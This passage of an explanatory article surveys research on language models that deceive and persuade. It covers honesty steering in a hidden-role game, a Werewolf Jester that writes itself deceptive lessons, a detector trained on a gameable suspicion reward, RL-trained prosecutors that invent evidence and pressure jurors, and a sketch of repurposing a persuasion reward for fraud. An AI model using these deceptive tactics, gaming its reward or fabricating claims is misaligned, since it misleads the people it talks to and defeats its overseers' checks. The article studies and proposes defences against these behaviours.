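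The researchers also tried two ways of changing the model itself, using Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent. The first, activation steering, changes the numbers the model computes as it processes text but leaves its weights the same. Researchers find a direction in those numbers that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, then push the numbers in the honest direction. The second, called CATCH, trains a small adapter to prefer honest answers even when the model's input contains small, deliberately unhelpful changes. Each row in the table covers 49 games.

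| Intervention | Informed agent deceived | Somebody entered the death room | Informed agent had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, weakest setting | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, strength 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, strength 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strength 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Both methods worked well, although the researchers had developed them on other kinds of dishonesty. Honesty reduced the informed agent's chance of getting a room to itself, partly because the other agents ran faster and could act on a warning before the informed agent voted. The evidence covers one model, and some members of the team also helped develop the methods.

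CATCH produced honest warnings nearly every time, but someone entered the death room in 22% of games. Its warnings were short, and 37% of the uninformed agents expressed doubts about them, compared with 4% for the longer warnings under the strongest steering. One player who had chosen the death room replied to such a warning with "I think you're trying to trick us" and did not change its plan.

### Lessons that models write for themselves

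An agent can also learn to deceive without any change to its weights. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester to a game with six villagers, a doctor and two werewolves. The Jester wins only by being voted out, and then everybody else loses. The Jester therefore has to look like a werewolf to the villagers without being recognised as the Jester.

After each game, the model reviewed it from the Jester's point of view and wrote new lessons, which went into the Jester's prompt for the next game. One of GPT-4.1's lessons was to "escalate suspicion on multiple players in quick succession" to seem erratic and untrustworthy. One of DeepSeek-V3.1's was to vote for somebody other than the main suspect, as a werewolf protecting a partner might, but only after the main suspect was out of the game. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 52 lessons, and 71% of them involved imitating a werewolf.

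DeepSeek's Jester won three of its ten games without the lessons and seven of ten with them. Llama 3.3's rose from four wins to six, and GPT-4.1's fell from seven to six. Ten games are too few to establish any of these changes. In a larger test of GPT-4.1, with about 30 games per condition and roles assigned at random each time, the Jester's win rate rose from 63% to 93%.

These lessons show that a model can describe a deceptive tactic and reuse it, but they don't show a lasting change in disposition, because deleting the notes removes them. Mittal argues that the style of deception depends on the model rather than the role. When the models labelled their own statements, DeepSeek mostly reported making things up as the Jester, while Llama mostly reported diverting attention in the same role. But GPT-4.1 mainly reported distorting facts as the Jester and misrepresenting its role or intentions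 as a werewolf, so the role seems to matter too. The labels also rely on the models reporting their own deception accurately.

### Training the listener

Telling listeners to be more suspicious is a poor defence, because they need to reject lies and still accept true warnings. In the original version of the death-room game, players who expressed doubts about an honest agent's warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for players who didn't.

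Saad and colleagues tried to train that judgement in a simplified five-player Avalon with three good players, two evil players and no Merlin or Assassin. One good player, the Investigator, has to name both evil players. The researchers built 250 games by fixing the roles and mission results in advance, giving every speaker except the Investigator a tactic and a skill level, and having language models write the discussions.

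Another model wrote the Investigator's reasoning after each round. For each player, the reasoning includes the case for their being good or evil, a suspicion level from "minimal" to "extreme," and a guess at what they believe. For strong suspects, it also covers what they want others to believe. The model didn't know the players' roles, but a judge that did chose between two versions of the reasoning. In the final round, the chosen version named the correct pair in 93% of games.

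The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate this reasoning in 225 games, then used GRPO with 16 samples per prompt. They kept the other 25 games for testing. Two of the original reward's five parts were flawed because the model could earn full marks on them without finding anybody.

One part measured how many players had both cases written out and a final choice of "good" or "evil," whether or not the choice was right. The other measured suspicion:

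0.6 × (share of players with a valid suspicion level) + 0.4 × (share of evil players rated "strong" or "extreme")

Rating all four players "extreme" earns 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, the maximum, even though it doesn't identify who is evil. Once every sample in a group earns the maximum for some part of the reward, that part no longer distinguishes good samples from bad ones, so it gives GRPO no training signal.

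In the revised version, the first part counts correct choices. The second compares each evil player with each good player, giving 1 if the evil player has the higher suspicion level, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so rating everybody "extreme" now earns only 0.5.

With the original rewards, the trained model named about three players per round, although it had the information that there were always two. A third part of the reward, the F1 score for the names, did little to discourage this, because two correct names and a wrong one still score 4/5. Averaged over three training runs, the model named exactly the right pair at the end of 33% of the test games. With the revised rewards, it named about two players per round and named the right pair in 64% of games.

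The best version also learned to label each speaker's tactic. It solved 18 of the 25 games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 12 with the same prompt. The researchers trained this version only once, and a two-game gap between models means little.

They then tested the detectors on 20 recorded games of Avalon between people. Every trained detector identified the evil players more accurately across the rounds than the untrained model, but the final verdicts were not reliably better. The detector that did best on the artificial games identified the right pair in 7 of the 20 games, while the untrained model identified it in 4 or 8, depending on the prompt.

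The artificial dialogue may be part of the reason. The most skilled evil speakers used only tactics from the opportunistic and adversarial lists, and the most skilled good speakers used only cooperative ones. A detector could learn how a language model writes when told to use "strategic omission," but that may not help it recognise a person who leaves something out.

Saad and colleagues describe their work as resisting deception as well as identifying it, but their detector only reads transcripts. It doesn't vote or argue, and the evil players never adapt to it. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates faced a harder test because the impostors trained against them in turn.

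The Jester shows how a deceiver could exploit a detector that relies on suspicion. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, the village won all 11 games with GPT-4.1 in every seat, because the most suspicious player was usually a werewolf. With the Jester in the game, the village won 35% of games. An external model that read transcripts from the main experiment recognised the Jester 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four roles.

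## From game players to influence over people

It is unclear how well an agent trained in a deduction game would persuade someone who gets a text message from a stranger. That person knows less than Saad and colleagues' Investigator, who knew that two of the other players were evil. The best experiments on people used general-purpose chatbots or models trained on political conversations, not agents trained in deduction games. Zhang and colleagues did test the Refiner with 16 volunteers, but only in games of Werewolf. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues warn that success against language models doesn't establish success with people, who may react differently to confidence, deception or uncertainty.

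### Replacing the vote

The training methods need a listener and something to measure, which doesn't have to be a vote. The Refiner's reward compares the probabilities of desired and undesired replies. A fraudster could use the same formula with "I've sent the transfer" as the desired reply and "I'll call my bank first" as the undesired one. In *social engineering* (tricking people into giving away access or information), the desired reply might contain a password. A seller would want an order, and a political campaign would want a promise to vote.

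Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that others could repurpose their work for manipulation or social engineering. They call for strict guardrails but don't propose any. Their method already works outside deduction games: they trained a new Refiner on dialogues from Sotopia, a simulation that includes bargaining, and it slightly improved agents' scores there. This doesn't show that a skill learned in Werewolf would transfer. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also trains a persuader outside hidden-role games, using a reward based partly on the beliefs of a frozen model listener.

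Some of the misuse has already begun. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations. They add that a shortage of human workers used to limit scams and coercive campaigns. The experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) needed no special training for persuasion. The prompt told the model to argue that a conspiracy theory was true and allowed it to invent evidence. Two of the four studies used this prompt on commercial models with their default safety settings.

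Other parts of the training depend on the game. Several rewards rely on the game program's record of every player's role. A fraudster has no such record of what a target knows or wants, but can count payments as easily as votes are counted in the game. Players also have to stay for the discussion, while a fraudster's target can delete a message or hang up.

Werewolf players have agreed to be lied to, which makes the lying acceptable but also puts them on guard. A bank's customer has not agreed to it and may be less suspicious, so deception could be easier outside the game. Higher stakes may make it harder, because a person who could lose their savings has more reason to check a claim with somebody else than a player who could lose a few minutes.

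The biggest uncertainty is probably how the listeners will respond. The hidden players that He, Li and colleagues trained lost their advantage when the listeners were switched from one language model to another, and people may differ from both models. Training against varied listeners might reduce this loss. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares two groups of persuaders. One group trained against simulated listeners who all updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, and the other trained against a mixture of listeners. The second group consistently changed beliefs more in new cases, apparently because it had learned to anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully.

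The same paper fits simulated listeners to real people. It estimates how individual judges weighed evidence, using their verdicts in 56,623 historical cases at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. If such models predict people well, a persuader could practise on them without contacting anyone, for honest or dishonest purposes.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The strongest direct evidence about AI influence over people comes from four preregistered experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders.

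In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the effects in points on the agreement scale.

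| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

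Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages did remove its lead. In the second experiment, the researchers made some AI persuaders write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending it, roughly matching the debaters. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. The limited AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

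The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion. The limits also changed speed and length, and participants may have taken a long message as a sign of a strong case.

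Length limits in the games, such as the 100-word cap on the Refiner's drafts, remove much of what gave the AI its lead over the debaters. An agent that seems only moderately persuasive in a game might therefore do much better when it can write as much as it likes, even if it learned nothing new in training.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is based on these increases, not on the total amounts donated.

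Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would protect voters better than fraud victims, because a scam can succeed with a single payment.

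The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the largest possible loss was £1. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that people might respond differently to someone they know, or in speech, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to get outside a paid survey. The results show that chatbots can beat skilled people in this setting, but not how often they would get the chance elsewhere.

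### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

In an earlier set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of training models to persuade people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

In one method, which resembles the Refiner's training, the researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations with people to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. During a new conversation, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuader's weights didn't change. In another method, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the persuader to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

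| Method, applied to open models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The reward model raised the persuasion score of an open 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so an actor with few resources could use this method. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

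The reward model reduced accuracy slightly, but other ways of increasing persuasion reduced it more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use lots of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appeared because models run out of solid facts when they try to make a great many claims.

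*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found instead that supervised fine-tuning increased the change in people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect, and that further training on preferences between texts added nothing. But the experiment was much smaller, with about 340 people in that comparison, and was not preregistered. Neither result shows what reinforcement learning in a game would do.

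Listeners can't be relied on to filter out the errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) finds that the listener's confidence matters. When people were only 50% sure of their answer, its exploratory analysis predicts that a persuader would succeed with 82% of those who started with the right answer and 83% of those who started with the wrong one. At 90% confidence, persuaders arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 points. Felix, who had no idea whether to believe Ben or David, was in the same position as the people who were 50% sure.

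### A prosecutor who invents evidence

The best evidence on how reinforcement learning affects accuracy comes from experiments in which the listeners are language models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to play prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor spoke three times to a larger Qwen model playing a juror, and was rewarded for raising the juror's stated probability of convicting.

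When the juror started out 10% in favour of conviction, the smaller prosecutor raised that figure by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. The trained prosecutor therefore left the juror at about 96% on average across 100 test cases, even though the strength of the evidence must have varied. It also invented more than six claims per case, up from about one before training, and pressed the juror more often, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief."

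Although the models had trained only as prosecutors, after training they also made up more facts when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house. Wei and colleagues also cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a commercial model without this training, used improper tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

Many of the prosecutor's fabrications may not be lies in the strict sense. When the researchers asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, later versions were more likely to accept them. The models also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. A safety test that detects only statements a model can recognize as false would miss these cases, even though they mislead the listener just as much.

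### What law and company policies cover

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

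An agent that talked pensioners out of their savings would clearly break the ban. A chatbot that won votes with many partly false claims would be harder to prosecute, because someone would have to show that it impaired the voters' decisions and that significant harm was likely. The ban applies to selling, deploying or using a system, so an experiment with model players doesn't break it simply by rewarding deception.

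The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models for these risks and to reduce any they find unacceptable.

The companies' policies on persuasion differ and change often. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the capability not yet well enough understood. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework and left the risk to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

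### Changing what the reward measures

A developer can act earlier, by changing the reward. Wei and colleagues had a model check each trial for 11 prohibited strategies, including false information, threats and misrepresenting real evidence. Apart from a small term for correct formatting, the reward became

r = (final belief − starting belief) − 0.3 × (number of prohibited strategies used)

Suppose the juror starts at 0.1. A prosecutor who invents a witness and threatens the juror might raise this to 0.9, but after a 0.6 penalty the reward is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A prosecutor who sticks to the evidence and raises it to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.4, so training now favours honest argument.

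The penalty cut the number of prohibited strategies by more than half, but it left the prosecutors less persuasive than those trained without it. The best results came from first training the model on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini and then adding the penalty. Threats and pressure declined more than distortion of the facts. The formula may be part of the reason, since inventing six witnesses carries the same penalty as inventing one. Counting each false claim would fix this, although the penalty would still depend on the checking model detecting them.

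Two simpler safeguards did little to stop the models from using prohibited strategies. Listing the strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the models returned to them during training, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the strategies were forbidden. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims made them nearly perfect at it, yet they used about as many prohibited strategies as before. The reward depended only on conviction, so it gave the prosecutor model no incentive to apply this skill.

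Another option is to reward a speaker for making the listener's beliefs more accurate. Sarkar and colleagues did this, but their crewmate agents still invented evidence. Such a reward also requires somebody to know the truth, which is possible for a maths problem or a product's specifications but not for a question like whether Britain should raise a tax, which has no agreed correct answer.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues propose judging a social agent on whether it understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a good purpose. They warn that rewarding only the effect could produce effective but harmful influence. Rewarding agreement, for example, may teach a group to conform. Their own game reward covers the first two criteria, and a werewolf's reward for misdirecting the village shows why the third matters. A program can look up who the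 werewolves are, but people would have to decide what counts as a good purpose, and they might disagree.

Developers could also test for deception before and after training. The test has to include concealment and evasion, since the agents trained by He, Li and colleagues told fewer outright lies outside the game but did not become more truthful. It should also cover tasks unlike the training, because the agents that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also made things up when selling houses. Tests with model listeners can detect such changes cheaply, but measuring how persuasive the model has become requires human listeners.

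Telling people that they are talking to an AI protects them from persuasion less than one might expect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so their results don't show what effect a warning would have had. But they cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may still be entitled to know. Telling them that a chatbot earns a reward when they buy gives them a better reason to discount what it says than telling them it is an AI.

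The experiment with slower, shorter messages suggests that a platform could also limit how much an automated account writes in political or sales conversations. The platform would not have to judge whether each claim is true. However, the limit would also restrict honest and useful information, and the AI would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater and would not get tired.

All of these measures depend on a developer or platform that wants to apply them. Somebody who trains an open model to commit fraud will leave the penalty out.

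### Tutoring and mediation

Making agents worse at persuasion would have drawbacks too. Ben's true accusation failed because it didn't convince Felix, and some honest warnings in the death-room game failed for the same reason. A doctor's assistant or a fire warning can also fail because it doesn't convince people.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest uses in which influencing listeners also serves their interests. A tutoring agent could be rewarded for working out what a student has misunderstood and then explaining it in a way that leads the student to the right answer. A mediator could be rewarded for identifying what the two sides still disagree about before it proposes a compromise. An agent that helps a team plan could be rewarded for increasing agreement among its members, provided that it doesn't silence useful objections.

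Tutoring is the strongest of these cases because a program can check the result by giving the student a new problem to solve without help. This shows whether the explanation taught them anything or merely got them to agree. Students have also asked to have their beliefs changed. Mediation is less clear-cut, since an agreement can leave one side worse off, and a reward for reaching one would encourage the agent to pressure whoever gives in more easily.

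Persuasive AI might also help people with good arguments and little money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that it could let small charities compete with richer organisations, and that conversations full of information could leave citizens better informed, though they say this depends on whether the information is more accurate than what people would otherwise hear. Some of the models in their experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

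Models trained to persuade can be dishonest even when their goal is to help the listener. Wei and colleagues also tested their trained prosecutors as nutritionists who had to persuade a patient to improve their energy levels. In this role, the models invented substantially more facts than they had before training.
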